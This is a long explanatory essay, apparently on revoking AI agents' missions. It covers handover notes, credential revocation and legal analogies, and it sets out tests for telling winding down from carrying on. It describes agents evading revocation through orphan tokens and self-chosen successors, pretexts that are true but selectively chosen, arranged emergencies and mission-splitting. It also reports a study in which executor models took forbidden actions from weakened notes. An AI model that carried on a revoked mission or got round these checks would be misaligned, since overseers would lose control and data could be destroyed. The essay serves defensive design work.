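*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which covers assigning work to agents, lists authority, responsibility and accountability as separate things that a principal transfers. Taking the work back also involves several transfers, and a company can easily make one and forget another.

| What passes to the successor | Example in the migration | How to check it |
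|---|---|---|
| Information | What the agent copied, sent and scheduled | The successor's account matches the systems |
| Control of a resource | The ability to end the server rental | The successor's commands work and the agent's fail |
| Responsibility | The duty to deal with the rental charges from now on | A named successor has accepted it |

Some products let a user take control with little information. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user works directly in the agent's environment. A person who takes over the migration agent's screen at 14:00 would see the batch it was copying, but might not see the deletion scheduled for 18:00.

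### Choosing the successor and giving it new authority

A revoked agent shouldn't choose its successor, even if it knows which other agents understand its work. It could pick a copy of itself or another agent with the same goal, which would then continue the mission. This can happen without bad intent. If the migration agent looks for the agent best able to take over a half-finished database copy, it will probably choose one that is good at copying databases.

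Passing its credentials to a successor would have the same result more directly. The database would treat the successor's commands as the first agent's, and nobody reading the log could tell the two apart. *AI Identity* (2026) raises a similar objection to agents reusing their users' tokens, because services can no longer distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

Revoking the original token may not stop a successor that holds a different one. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that OAuth, a common standard for granting access, lets a program exchange one token for another without requiring a lasting link between them. Vault, a credential manager, normally revokes a token's "child" tokens along with it, but also allows "orphan" tokens that have no parent. If the migration agent had obtained an orphan token at 13:50 and passed it on, the recipient could keep using it after 14:00 unless the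 company revoked it separately or the database had a fence.

The simplest precaution is to make sure the agent has no credentials to pass on. Zhou and Zhang describe a custodian, a separate program that holds the credentials, checks whether each of the agent's requests is allowed, and carries out the operation itself.

Agents that can copy or modify themselves need a further rule. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each inherits the full permission, they can spend 200 between them. Under their proposed rules, revoking an agent's authority also cuts off all its descendants, including any that were offline at the time. A descendant can continue only if it receives a new grant of authority from a source outside the revoked line, and approvals from certifiers that it controls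 don't count. Restoring an exact copy of the old software doesn't restore its authority.

Zhu and Wang tested 32 decisions in each of two simulated setups, and all 64 came out as specified. As with their earlier procedure for confirming a stop, the guarantee covers only effects that pass through the checks. The prototype also doesn't verify who is calling it, which a real system would have to do.

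In the migration, the company could issue new authority as follows:

1. It retires the old approval and puts up the fences.
2. Someone responsible for the database names the successor.
3. That person writes a new approval that covers only the remaining duties, such as checking the old database and settling the rental. Copying the old approval would authorise the rest of the migration too.
4. The company's authorisation server issues the successor a token in its own name. *AI Identity* describes tokens with separate fields for the person and for the agent acting on that person's behalf, so that a service can check both.
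5. The successor compares the handover note with the systems, tests its access and accepts.

Zhu and Wang propose retiring the old agent and activating its replacement in a single step, so that the two never hold authority at the same time. This works for a planned upgrade, but a company shouldn't delay a revocation to find a replacement. The supervisor program can take over in the meantime with its own, narrower authority.

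In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) argue that stopping a system should require less evidence than restarting it. They propose giving the right to restrict and the right to restore to different parties. Their example is a group of delivery agents whose supervisor has closed a region. When the region reopens, the agents can reuse what they know about routes, but the system should reject any approval issued before the closure. The supervisor also shouldn't rely on the agents to report who has authority, since they are the ones under restriction.

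This is a position paper with no experiments, but its advice suits the migration. If the company decides to move its data after all, a new agent can use the old agent's list of copied records. The new agent should get permission from the company, even if the old agent says the move is approved.

### How handover notes lose their prohibitions

A successor with proper authority can still do something forbidden if the handover note plays down the prohibition. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this happens when one AI agent takes over from another.

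The researchers wrote office tasks in which an action, such as sending a document outside the company, needed an approval that was missing. In each run, a reviewer with all the information first identified the missing approval. A model then wrote a handover note, and a separate model call, the executor, read the note and chose an action from a fixed list. The executor couldn't see the full policy. The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model configurations, and the reviewer was correct in all of them.

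The researchers varied how the note came about. They counted a restriction as surviving if the note still made the action depend on the missing approval.

| How the restriction reached the executor | Restriction survived | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 100% | 0% |
| Shortened, with the required fields kept | 72.2% | 0% |
| Placed after a deadline | 65.8% | 28.3% |
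| Compared with an earlier exception | 61.7% | 24.2% |
| Worked into an existing plan | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described as low risk | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| Left for the next agent to sort out | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| Summarised several times | 2.8% | 31.9% |

Many of the damaged notes still mentioned the approval. In the paper's main example, the note calls a security review "a formality" that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the document anyway.

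Leaving the next agent to sort out the approval led to the most forbidden actions, even though repeated summaries removed more restrictions. A company that writes "please check whether deletion is still approved" in its handover note would take a similar risk, because the note gives the successor a vague duty instead of a prohibition.

Sun and colleagues then took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executor setups. Without added safeguards, the executors chose the forbidden action in 85.2% of the 128 runs. This fell to 1.6% when their instructions included a visible authorisation check, and to zero with a stricter instruction, a simulated permission lookup, or an instruction to request human approval. These safeguards did not repair the notes, so another agent that read them without such a check could still choose the forbidden action.

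Repairing the notes also worked. The researchers added four pieces of information: that the action must stop, which approval is missing, who can give it, and what to do in the meantime. The executors then recognised the restriction in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and never chose the forbidden action.

The instruction to stop mattered most. In a separate comparison with newly written notes, adding only that instruction cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the name of the missing approval cut them to 73.4%. Apparently, telling a model that approval is missing is often not enough to make it wait.

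These percentages don't measure how often real handovers go wrong, because the tasks were artificial and the researchers deliberately induced most of the distortions. They also told the executors to treat the note as authoritative and not to let caveats alone block an action, which probably raised the number of forbidden actions. In the runs with an authorisation check, the executor also saw a safe alternative, so the check may not explain the whole improvement. Results differed greatly between models. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action in the main experiment, while the worst configuration did so in 58.3% of its runs.

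The study also didn't test revocation. Its agents lacked an approval they might still get, whereas the company had withdrawn the migration agent's approval. A clear notice of revocation might be harder for an agent to play down, but nobody seems to have tested this. The authorisation check was also only an instruction to a model, so a company still needs fences wherever a mistake would be unacceptable.

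### A handover note for the migration

Suppose the supervisor program has cancelled the deletion and released the lock, and the company's IT manager is handing over to the database administrator. The manager could write:

> **Customer database: handover at 14:20.** The company revoked the migration at 14:00, and no migration is now approved. Under a new approval, valid until 18:00 today, you may read both databases, manage the old database's locks and scheduled jobs, and contact the hosting company. The supervisor program checked the next four facts at 14:15. The old database holds all 1,000,000 records, and customers can update them. The new server holds copies of 600,000 records, some of which may already be out of date. The scheduler has confirmed that it will not run the 18:00 deletion. The mail service now refuses migration emails, but it accepted one last batch just after 14:00. We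 do not know whether the hosting company received a request at 13:59 to extend the rental by a month. Two obligations remain open. The new server bills by the hour, and customers who received an email may need a correction. Please accept or decline by 14:30.

The prohibitions follow, each with the four pieces of information that Sun and colleagues added to their notes:

| Do not | Approval needed | Who can give it | Until then |
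|---|---|---|---|
| Copy any more records | A new migration approval | Head of IT | Keep using the old database |
| Delete the old database | A new deletion approval | Head of IT | Leave the job cancelled |
| Delete the 600,000 copies or end the rental | Confirmation that the old database is intact and the logs are saved | IT manager | Leave the copies in place |
| Email customers about the move | An approved text | Head of customer service | Answer individual questions |

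The note leaves out phrases such as "60% complete" or "400,000 remaining", which could prompt its reader to restart the migration. It also gives a 14:30 deadline for a reply, so the manager will know then whether to look for someone else.

If the successor is an agent, the company should save the note where other agents can't edit it, and pass on the original rather than a summary at any later handover. In the experiment, repeated summaries preserved almost none of the restrictions.

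### What lawyers and trustees must hand over

People in positions of trust can also lose their authority partway through a job, and the law sets out which duties they still have. Two American rules are especially useful for comparison because they leave the person with different amounts of power.

US states base their conduct rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Under Model Rule 1.16(d), a lawyer whose work for a client ends must take steps "to the extent reasonably practicable to protect a client's interests". The corresponding paragraph in the version published by the North Dakota Courts gives examples: giving reasonable notice, allowing time to hire another lawyer, returning papers and property, and refunding any advance payment that the lawyer hasn't earned or spent.

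The Uniform Trust Code is a model law on trusts, in which a trustee manages property for other people. Section 707 covers trustees who have resigned or been removed. The Kansas Judicial Council reproduces the section with the official comment.

| | Lawyer, Model Rule 1.16(d) | Former trustee, section 707 |
|---|---|---|
| What to deliver | "papers and property to which the client is entitled", and unearned advance payments | "the trust property within the trustee's possession" |
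| To whom | The client | A cotrustee, the successor or another person entitled to it |
| Timing | Reasonable notice, and time for the client to hire another lawyer | "expeditiously" |
| Power that remains | The rule grants none to continue the case | "the powers necessary to protect the trust property", until delivery |

A lawyer must take all reasonable steps to limit the consequences for the client even if the client dismissed them unfairly, according to the official comment in *Me. R. Prof. Cond. 1.16*, Maine's version of the rule. A revoked agent should likewise hand over its information even if the revocation was a mistake.

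The Model Rules don't define a client's "papers", so it can be unclear what a lawyer must hand over. ABA Journal's *Which papers do lawyers have to return to former clients?* describes an ethics opinion about a lawyer who had worked for a municipality for ten years. The municipality wanted its new lawyer to have every file. The law firm Stinson explains that the rules also let a lawyer keep some papers where other law permits. A company can avoid both problems by listing what an agent must hand over and letting the agent keep nothing.

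A former trustee keeps some power because the property may need protection before a successor arrives. If a cotrustee is still in office, the former trustee has no such power and, according to the official comment, there is no reason to grant any. A court can appoint a special fiduciary (a temporary manager) to avoid relying on the former trustee.

If a supervisor program or administrator can already protect the database, the company is in much the same position as a trust with a remaining cotrustee. The agent then needs to provide only information, as the lawyer does. Protective powers like the trustee's make sense only when nobody else can act in time.

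Even then, the company should be stricter than section 707, which leaves these powers with a trustee removed for a serious breach of trust unless a court orders otherwise. Trustees have a reason to behave because they remain liable for what they do, but an agent can't pay damages. The company should also define the powers more narrowly, by listing the permitted acts, because an agent with a general duty to protect the company's interests might decide that finishing the copy protects them.

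Some states make the transfer easier. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Delivery of Property by Former Trustee* (2024), ownership passes to the successor without any action by the former trustee. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Delivery of property by former trustee* requires the former trustee to sign documents acknowledging the transfer if the successor reasonably asks. Minnesota's approach is the better model for agents, because the successor's access shouldn't depend on the revoked agent's cooperation.

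### When nobody accepts

A handover can fail because the chosen successor declines, doesn't answer or can't act. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that existing methods for transferring control balance the quality of decisions against delay and the burden of coordination. It argues that methods for modern agents must also allow for uncertainty about whether a person is available.

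Suppose nobody answers the IT manager's note, and the manager then leaves for the day. The supervisor program should put the systems into a safe state, alert people in a fixed order and give up its own temporary access at a deadline:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 to 14:05 | The supervisor program cancels the deletion, then releases the lock |
| 14:20 | The IT manager asks the database administrator to take over |
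| 14:30 | With no acceptance, the program alerts the deputy administrator |
| 14:45 | It alerts the head of IT |
| 15:30 | Its temporary access to the databases and scheduler ends |

The alerts can continue after 15:30, since sending them doesn't require database access. The rental charges also continue, but customers can update their records, and the records won't be deleted. The company can leave things like this overnight at a small cost.

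The deadline is safe only if the systems can keep running without the program afterwards. If the new server held the only copies of some records and somebody had to renew its rental every evening, ending the program's access would cause the loss it was meant to prevent. In that case, before the mission starts, the company should find a successor who is certain to be available. A mission that may end at the weekend may also need a later deadline, but the longer wait shouldn't give the program any new powers.

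A missed deadline also shouldn't return control to the revoked agent, or to any other agent that volunteers. Trust law has a fixed order for replacing a trustee. Illinois General Assembly's *Vacancy in trusteeship; appointment of successor* treats the position as vacant if the person named as trustee declines it, and requires the vacancy to be filled if no trustee remains. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the first choice is the person named in the trust's terms. If there is none, the main beneficiaries can unanimously choose someone, and if they don't, a court appoints a trustee. The code gives the former trustee no role in the choice.

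A company has no court to make the final appointment, so the last entry on its list should be a post that somebody always fills, such as the security manager on duty. Whoever holds that post should already have the access needed to take over.

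## How to tell winding down from carrying on with the mission

The duty manager who takes over a revoked mission, or the supervisor program that acts before anyone answers, has to decide which of the remaining acts count as cleaning up. That can be hard, because one act can both make things safe and advance the task. Suppose the migration agent asks at 14:01 to finish the copy. It argues that having two databases with different contents is dangerous because staff might read the wrong one, and that another hour of copying would remove the risk. Each claim is at least plausible, but granting the request would complete the migration that the company has just called off.

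An agent that gives a true reason to keep working may still be carrying on with the mission. If it was built to complete its task, it may well pick out the facts that favour completing it, and almost any unfinished task leaves some risk that finishing would remove. A true reason chosen this way is harder to deal with than a false one, which someone can check against the logs.

Access controls won't catch an agent that carries on with its mission when it should be winding down. Credentials record what an agent may do but not why, so a service can correctly accept a request that no longer has a purpose. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes this as "the valid request made for an invalid reason". A fence stops what the draft calls "ghost execution", the use of credentials that outlive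 the mission. But an agent could still use its separate authority for residual actions to pursue the old purpose.

People who lose authority partway through a task don't always stop, although Bucci and colleagues write that they do. Several areas of law have had to distinguish winding down from carrying on with the task.

### Winding up a partnership

Under section 802 of the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, a model law that many US states have adopted, a partnership continues after dissolution only to wind up its business. The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Establish the Uniform Partnership Act* reproduces section 803, which lists what the person in charge of winding up may do, including closing the business, transferring its property, discharging its liabilities and performing "other necessary acts".

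One power on the list lets the person preserve the business "as a going concern for a reasonable time". Minnesota's statutes use the same wording. A restaurant could therefore go on serving dinner after its owners have dissolved the partnership. This makes sense if they want to sell it, since a buyer will usually pay more for a restaurant with staff and regular customers than for an empty kitchen. But a diner couldn't tell whether the owners were winding up or carrying on, because the daily work is the same and only its purpose and duration differ.

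If a company borrowed this rule for the migration, the agent could keep copying for "a reasonable time" to hand over a complete and more valuable copy. The power is easier to accept for partners because they own the business and share in the sale price. The rule also has safeguards, since a partner who left wrongfully has no right to take part in the winding up and a court can supervise it for good cause.

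Partners can also change their minds and resume business. According to the official comment, this doesn't take away rights that others have already acquired. If a lender has called in a loan because of the dissolution, the loan stays called in, and a lease that ended with the dissolution stays ended.

An agent might argue that it should keep the mission ready to resume in case its principal reconsiders. Leaving the 600,000 copies where they are does this and takes few resources. Asking the hosting company to reserve a larger server would go too far, because the principal hasn't asked to keep that option and the host might turn away other customers.

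### Finishing work after a principal's death

French law requires an agent to finish what he has begun if the principal dies and delay would be dangerous. Criminocorpus' *Code civil* (2023) reproduces the 1804 text of Article 1991 of the Civil Code, which puts the second condition as "s'il y a péril en la demeure". French Business Law's *Article 1991 of the French Civil Code* translates this as "peril in the house", but *demeure* here means delay.

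The duty in Article 1991 arises on the principal's death, so it is a poor precedent for revocation. A dead principal can't give instructions, and his heirs may not know about the business yet, so it is reasonable to guess that he would have wanted urgent work finished. A principal that revokes a mission has said what it wants. The article therefore supports finishing work after revocation only if the work has begun, delay is dangerous and nobody with authority can decide. The last condition isn't met at 14:00 on a working day, when the company's staff can decide for themselves.

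The duty is lighter when the agent dies. Under Article 2010, which Criminocorpus also reproduces, the agent's heirs must notify the principal and meanwhile do what the circumstances require in the principal's interest. They don't have to complete the agent's task. The supervisor program has a similar role when nobody accepts a handover.

### Government shutdowns in the United States

Many US federal agencies depend on money that Congress approves for one year at a time. If Congress is late, the Antideficiency Act generally forbids them to take on new financial obligations. Such a lapse is closer to expiry than to revocation, since nobody has accused the agencies of wrongdoing. But officials usually believe in their agency's work, and government lawyers have argued for more than forty years about how much of it those officials may continue.

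Before 1980, agencies mostly carried on when their funding lapsed. Budget officials told them to avoid hiring, new grants and other nonessential spending, but let employees keep working. In October 1979, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lost its own funding. It decided to limit its spending to what was "essential to maintain day-to-day operations" and stayed open. If even the auditor could read "essential" this generously, limiting an agent to "essential" work probably won't restrain it.

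Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti rejected this practice in the Justice Department's *Applicability of the Antideficiency Act Upon a Lapse in an Agency's Appropriation* (1980). An agency without funding could spend money only on the "orderly termination" of its functions, unless another law authorised more. He limited that spending to "those minimal obligations necessary to closing their agencies".

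Civiletti also rejected two arguments that a revoked agent might use. The first was that an agency could continue because spending money now would avoid greater costs later. The second was that it could rely on Congress to approve the spending afterwards, as Congress had done in each of the previous four years. He reasoned that Congress would not have needed to approve the spending if it had already been lawful. Similarly, an agent that expects its principal to reverse the revocation still has no authority until that happens.

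In October 1980, funding lapsed across most of the government, and Civiletti wrote a second opinion, the Justice Department's *Authority for the Continuance of Government Functions During a Temporary Lapse* (1981). The statute already allowed agencies to employ people in emergencies involving "the safety of human life or the protection of property". Civiletti set two conditions for using this exception:

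- The work has a "reasonable and articulable connection" to the safety of life or the protection of property.
- Delay is reasonably likely to compromise one of these "in some degree".

According to a footnote, employees carrying out an orderly shutdown may guard the agency's property until another agency can do so, comply with laws on staff rights and government information, and pass matters to other agencies that still have funding, but only to the minimum extent necessary. Civiletti added that agencies shouldn't start closing procedures that would be justified only if the lapse in funding lasted longer than they expect. An AI agent can also wind down too much, for instance by dismantling a server that its principal only wanted it to stop using.

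The phrase "in some degree" allowed an overly broad reading of the 1981 opinion. To prevent this, Congress added a sentence to 31 U.S.C. 1342 in 1990. The text in the U.S. Code (2012) excludes "ongoing, regular functions of government" from the emergency exception unless suspending them would "imminently threaten" life or property.

The Justice Department's *Government Operations in the Event of a Lapse in Appropriations* (1995) argued that the amendment mostly clarified what "emergency" already meant, but the opinion still tightened Civiletti's second condition to "in some significant degree". It gives the example of routine maintenance of government vehicles, which an agency could have claimed was an emergency under the old wording because a short delay makes the vehicles slightly less safe. An AI agent could find a similar link to safety in most of its work.

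The closest parallel to an agent's pretext is the processing of tax payments during a government shutdown. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) kept processing payments during the 42-day shutdown that began in October 2025. The IRS maintained that it had to process the money to protect it from loss. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, had rejected the same argument in 2021 after an earlier shutdown. GAO accepted that staff could guard the tax returns that contained payments, but found that the IRS hadn't shown why protecting the money required processing it. Processing payments is also part of the IRS's ordinary work, so the agency had a reason to favour processing them over only guarding them, even if it sincerely believed its argument.

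### Five tests for a residual action

The five tests below are new and combine ideas from these laws. No court or standards body has adopted them, and no one has tried them on working agents. An act counts as winding down only if it meets all five.

| Test | Condition | Closest idea in law |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Stopping without this act would cause harm | The emergency exception in 31 U.S.C. 1342 |
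| Purpose | The act would still be needed if the mission's goal had no value | Continuing a partnership only to wind it up |
| Size | No smaller act would prevent the harm | The "minimal obligations" of the 1980 opinion |
| Commitment | The act leaves the principal with no new commitment | The ban on new financial obligations |
| Time | The act ends by a fixed time | The "reasonable time" of section 803, made stricter |

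The harm test separates damage from a lost benefit. Stopping the agent at 14:00 means 400,000 records won't reach the new server, but the company has chosen to give up that benefit. The locked database counts as damage because customers can no longer do something they could do before the mission. The test rules out arguments such as "customers will miss out on a faster service".

The test doesn't catch harm that an agent has arranged in advance. The Congressional Research Service describes how agencies used to spend their money too early and then ask Congress for more. Congress had to pay or let services stop, a situation known as a "coercive deficiency". An agent could do the same by deliberately creating the half-finished password change described earlier. Finishing the change would then pass the test.

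The purpose test deals most directly with pretexts. If the company were never going to use the new server, somebody would still have to release the lock and cancel the deletion, but there would be no reason to copy another record. A considerable advantage of this test is that nobody has to work out the agent's motives to apply it.

The purpose test gives the wrong answer when the mission itself was meant to protect something. Suppose an agent loses its authority while repairing a security hole that attackers are already using. The test forbids finishing the repair, because there would be no reason to finish it if closing the hole had no value. US shutdown law avoids this mistake. Air traffic controllers keep directing aircraft during short shutdowns, even though that is their regular job, because planes are still flying.

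With the size test, the company can accept an agent's description of a danger and still refuse the remedy it proposes. GAO, for example, agreed that somebody had to protect the tax payments but not that the IRS had to process them. Whoever lists the alternatives can influence the answer, though. An agent that favours finishing may leave out the smaller act, so the supervisor program or a person should make the list. The agent could also split the mission into pieces, asking to copy one more batch to complete a table and then another to complete the next, so the company should judge everything the agent has done since the revocation together.

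Under the commitment test, an agent may settle an existing obligation but not leave a new one behind. This rules out extending the server rental, placing orders, making promises or scheduling more jobs. The test is stricter than US shutdown law. The 1981 opinion argues that if Congress lets an agency hire firefighters in an emergency, it must also want them to have water and fire engines. An agent should have less freedom to buy what it considers necessary, because it could justify almost any purchase that way. But the test doesn't stop work that existing contracts cover, such as copying more records to a server the company has rented.

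A fixed time limit is also stricter than the "reasonable time" in partnership law, because an agent with a "reasonable" limit could keep working while people argued about what that meant. But a fixed limit wouldn't prevent the agent from completing a mission that needs only ten more minutes if the wind-down lasts 15.

The agent can propose an act and supply facts, but somebody else should apply the tests to each act separately. Otherwise an agent could combine guarding something with using it, and the good reason for guarding it would seem to justify using it. One permitted act also shouldn't automatically justify another. During an earlier shutdown, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration wrote temporary fishing limits, claiming an emergency, and the National Archives published them on the grounds that the emergency work required it. GAO found that the fishing limits weren't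 emergency work, and that one agency's exception couldn't authorize another agency to act.

### Applying the tests to four agents

The trading, drone and negotiation examples below are constructed, like the migration.

| Act after revocation | Harm | Purpose | Size | Commitment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish copying the database | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Buy back shares sold on loan | Passes | Passes | Depends on whether a trader is free | Passes | Passes if done before the market closes |
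| Fly a drone home | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Save video on the flight home | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Tell a supplier that a deal still stands | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The agent's best argument for finishing the database copy is that staff might confuse two databases with different contents. Blocking access to the new server removes that danger in seconds, so finishing the copy fails the size test even if the danger is real. It would pass the commitment and time tests, because the company is already renting the server and the copying would take only another hour. A rule of only "no new orders, and finish by 15:00" would have permitted the whole migration.

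An investment firm revokes a trading agent's authority at 14:00, and the market closes at 16:30. The agent has several orders waiting at the exchange. It owns 10,000 shares in one company and has borrowed and sold 2,000 shares in another. The firm must eventually buy those 2,000 shares back and return them, and there is no limit to what that could cost if their price rises.

Cancelling the waiting orders should come first, because any that go through after 14:00 would be new trades. Buying back the borrowed shares is easy to justify if nobody else can watch their price, because the purchase settles an obligation the firm already has. If a human trader is free, handing them the position is a smaller step. The 10,000 shares the firm owns can usually wait until a person decides, since the firm can't lose more than they are worth.

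The agent could still trade for profit while claiming to close its positions, for example by waiting all afternoon for a better price. A simple check on each order limits this. Let *q* be the current position in a share, negative if the firm has sold borrowed shares, and let *x* be the number the agent wants to buy, negative if it wants to sell. The exchange connection should accept the order only if *q* + *x* is closer to zero than *q* and does not have the opposite sign.

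With *q* = −2,000, an order to buy 2,000 shares would bring the position to zero, so the software allows it. An order to buy 2,500 would leave the firm owning 500 shares, so the software refuses it. It also refuses an order to sell another 500, which would increase the debt to 2,500 shares. These checks don't depend on the agent's reasons. The waiting problem needs a further rule, such as buying equal amounts every few minutes until the deadline.

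The check can increase the firm's risk if the two positions offset each other. Suppose both companies produce oil, and the agent sold borrowed shares in one to offset losses if shares in the other fell. If it buys back only the borrowed shares, it removes that protection and leaves the firm more exposed to the oil price. A trader should review both positions together before the agent closes either.

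Suppose a survey company revokes a drone's mission after the drone has photographed half of a farm. Switching off its motors would make it fall, so it needs permission to fly home or land somewhere safe. It may also need its camera to avoid trees and power lines, but it can steer by live images without saving them. Saving them would carry on the mission, because the saved pictures would have no use except for the survey.

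The drone's direct route home may cross the part of the farm it hasn't photographed, which is acceptable if the drone saves no pictures. If the company revoked the mission because the farmer objected to the filming, saving video on the way home would continue what he objected to. If the company wants evidence in case of an accident, it can save the drone's position, height and speed. A detour over the unphotographed fields to avoid strong wind is harder to judge from the ground. The company can reduce this problem by setting a return route before takeoff and asking a pilot to approve any large deviation.

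Suppose an agent has agreed on a price for 500 laptops but hasn't signed a contract. Five minutes after the company revokes the agent's authority, the supplier asks whether the deal still stands. Confirming it would be carrying on with the mission, even if the supplier could otherwise sell the laptops to somebody else. Losing the sale means losing the benefit of the mission, and the company may have wanted to drop the deal. Confirming could also create a commitment, because the supplier may start preparing the order.

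What an agent does after its authority is revoked may still bind its principal. Under Article 2008 of the French Civil Code, in the text from Criminocorpus, what an agent does without knowing that its authority has ended is valid. An agent that knows about the revocation can't rely on that rule, but the supplier might still have a claim if nobody told it, as the trader did in *Drew v Nunn*. Similarly, under section 804 of the partnership act, a partner's ordinary dealings can still bind a dissolved partnership if the other side had no notice of the dissolution.

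Staying silent could therefore harm the company too. A short notice that the agent no longer represents the company, with the name of a person to contact, passes all five tests. The company should set the wording in advance and preferably have other software send it, because an agent writing its own notice might mention a brief delay and ask the supplier to hold the price, which would keep the negotiation going.

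If the agent had instead signed a contract at 13:30, the deal might remain in force. A person should still answer the supplier, because the company may want to use a termination clause or negotiate a way out.

### When the tests forbid a necessary act

These tests are stricter than most of the laws they draw on, so they will sometimes forbid an act that should happen. Finishing the security repair is one example. Another is ordering more fuel for a building's backup generator after the agent has lost its authority to run the building. The order fails the commitment test, even if the building is a hospital. If such cases are common, strict tests could do more damage than the pretexts they prevent.

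The tests cover only what the agent may do without asking. A person can grant a new, narrow permission for anything else, much as Congress can fund a closed agency. For example, the security manager could authorise one named repair on one server until 15:00. She would grant this because of the danger she has seen, so it wouldn't revive the old mission. If she has an hour to decide, the agent loses little by asking her.

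The reply fails if nobody can decide in time. A hospital may have only minutes of power left, and a chemical plant may need an adjustment within seconds. For such cases, somebody has to write the exception before the mission starts. Bucci and colleagues accept that a system may sometimes have to continue without a current authority check, for instance when lives depend on it, but they want designers to justify each exception explicitly. Nobody will foresee every emergency, so the strict tests will do harm in some of them. Article 1991 covers a related gap, where the only person who could give permission has died.

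Asking a person also does little good if she knows only what the agent has told her. She may approve the same pretext that the tests were meant to stop, and her approval will make it look legitimate. This is most likely in an unusual emergency, where the logs don't show what she needs and the agent understands the system better than she does. She can ask another specialist, but that takes time.

Bucci and colleagues warn that people who face too many approval requests may grant broad authority to stop the interruptions. If the migration agent sends 40 requests at 14:01, a busy manager may tell it to do whatever is necessary, and it could finish the copy with her permission. The approval form should therefore accept only one named act on one named resource, with an end time. Leaving routine cleanup to the supervisor program also reduces the number of requests.

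Careful people will disagree about whether some acts are part of winding down. According to the Congressional Research Service, when Congress hasn't made clear whether support work should continue, the Justice Department has let the work go on if it keeps a permanently funded programme running, while GAO has generally wanted clear evidence that Congress intended this. GAO's approach suits revoked agents better, because the principal has already said it wants the mission to stop. If two reviewers can't agree about an act, the agent shouldn't do it under the wind-down rule, and anyone who still wants it done should have to approve it under their own name.

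## What would lead an agent to keep within the limits

An agent that keeps five minutes of access to the scheduler can do things nobody thought to forbid. If it still prefers to finish the migration, it may use any remaining permission to do so. A company would have less to guard against if the agent stopped preferring to finish once its authority ended. For more than ten years, alignment researchers have studied how to build such agents, though mostly with far more capable systems in mind.

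### What the shutdown function decides

*Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating those who order it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) add in *Corrigibility* that a corrigible agent should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Any agents it creates must be corrigible too. If the migration agent had built the email agent, it would have had to build one that also stops on revocation.

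Their model uses *utility functions*. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected number. The agent acts once, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and then the agent acts again. Its overall utility *U* combines two functions:

- *U* = *U*<sub>N</sub>, the normal function, if nobody presses the button;
- *U* = *U*<sub>S</sub>, the shutdown function, if somebody does.

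Soares and colleagues want a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses a button and pursue its normal goal otherwise. Pressing the button is like revoking a mission, except that it ends everything the agent does. The function should also give the agent no reason to prevent or cause the press, and make it build only agents that obey shutdown commands. In 2015 they knew of no function that did all of this.

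Once someone has pressed the button, whether the agent prefers to release a lock, write a report or do nothing depends only on the shutdown function, not the normal one. In the simplest version, every final act that counts as shutting down has the same high value, and every other act has the same low value. If stopping at once and releasing the lock first both count as shutting down, the agent has no preference between them. If the programmers define shutting down so loosely that it includes finishing the current job, the agent is equally willing to do that.

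Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a suitable shutdown function. In a footnote, they call this unrealistic because adequately defining safe shutdown behaviour is itself a difficult problem. Their theorems are about how to join the two functions, so a company can't use them to decide what should happen to its lock.

### Two ways to score the end of the migration

Suppose the company tries to write a shutdown function for the migration. The scores below are made up. At 14:00 there are two open hazards, the lock on the old database and the deletion due at 18:00. The agent could copy the remaining 400,000 records in 40 batches, with each batch counting as one act.

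Under the first score, the agent gets one point for each per cent of the records that end up on the new server and loses ten points for each hazard it leaves open. Under the second score, the agent gets no points for records on the new server. It loses ten points for each open hazard and one point for each act after the revocation.

| What the agent does after 14:00 | First score | Second score |
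|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 60 − 20 = 40 | −20 |
| Cancels the deletion, releases the lock and stops | 60 | −2 |
| Finishes the copy, then cancels the deletion and releases the lock | 100 | −42 |

The first score leads the agent to finish the copy. Its designer may only have wanted to avoid leaving a mess, but the mission's goal is a complete database, so rewarding one gives the agent its original goal again. An agent with this score could accept the revocation without resistance and still complete the migration.

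The second score leads to the right choice among these three options, but the agent could also run the deletion job immediately. That would remove the lock along with the old database and leave no deletion for 18:00. It takes one act and scores −1, which beats −2, but the company loses 400,000 records.

The designer can fix this by subtracting a point for every thousand records lost, which lowers the score for early deletion to −401. But designers of a shutdown function can only penalise the harmful shortcuts they foresee. Soares and colleagues describe an unforeseen shortcut from 2002, when a computer search was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

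The repaired score can also make the agent do too little. Suppose the deletion is scheduled as 12 jobs, one for each table, and the company lists them as a single hazard. The agent would lose 12 points by cancelling them all and avoid a penalty of only ten, so it releases the lock and leaves the deletion in place. Raising the penalty for a hazard to 1,000 points fixes this too, but then the agent can take hundreds of further acts to remove anything on the list of hazards and still score better. If it can get "incomplete copy" onto the list, it would lose far fewer points by copying 40 more batches than by leaving the copy incomplete.

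Counting acts is also harder than it looks. An agent could put the whole copy into one script, which the company might carelessly count as a single act. The company could count changed records instead, but cancelling the deletion, however important, changes no records.

### Removing the reason to avoid or seek revocation

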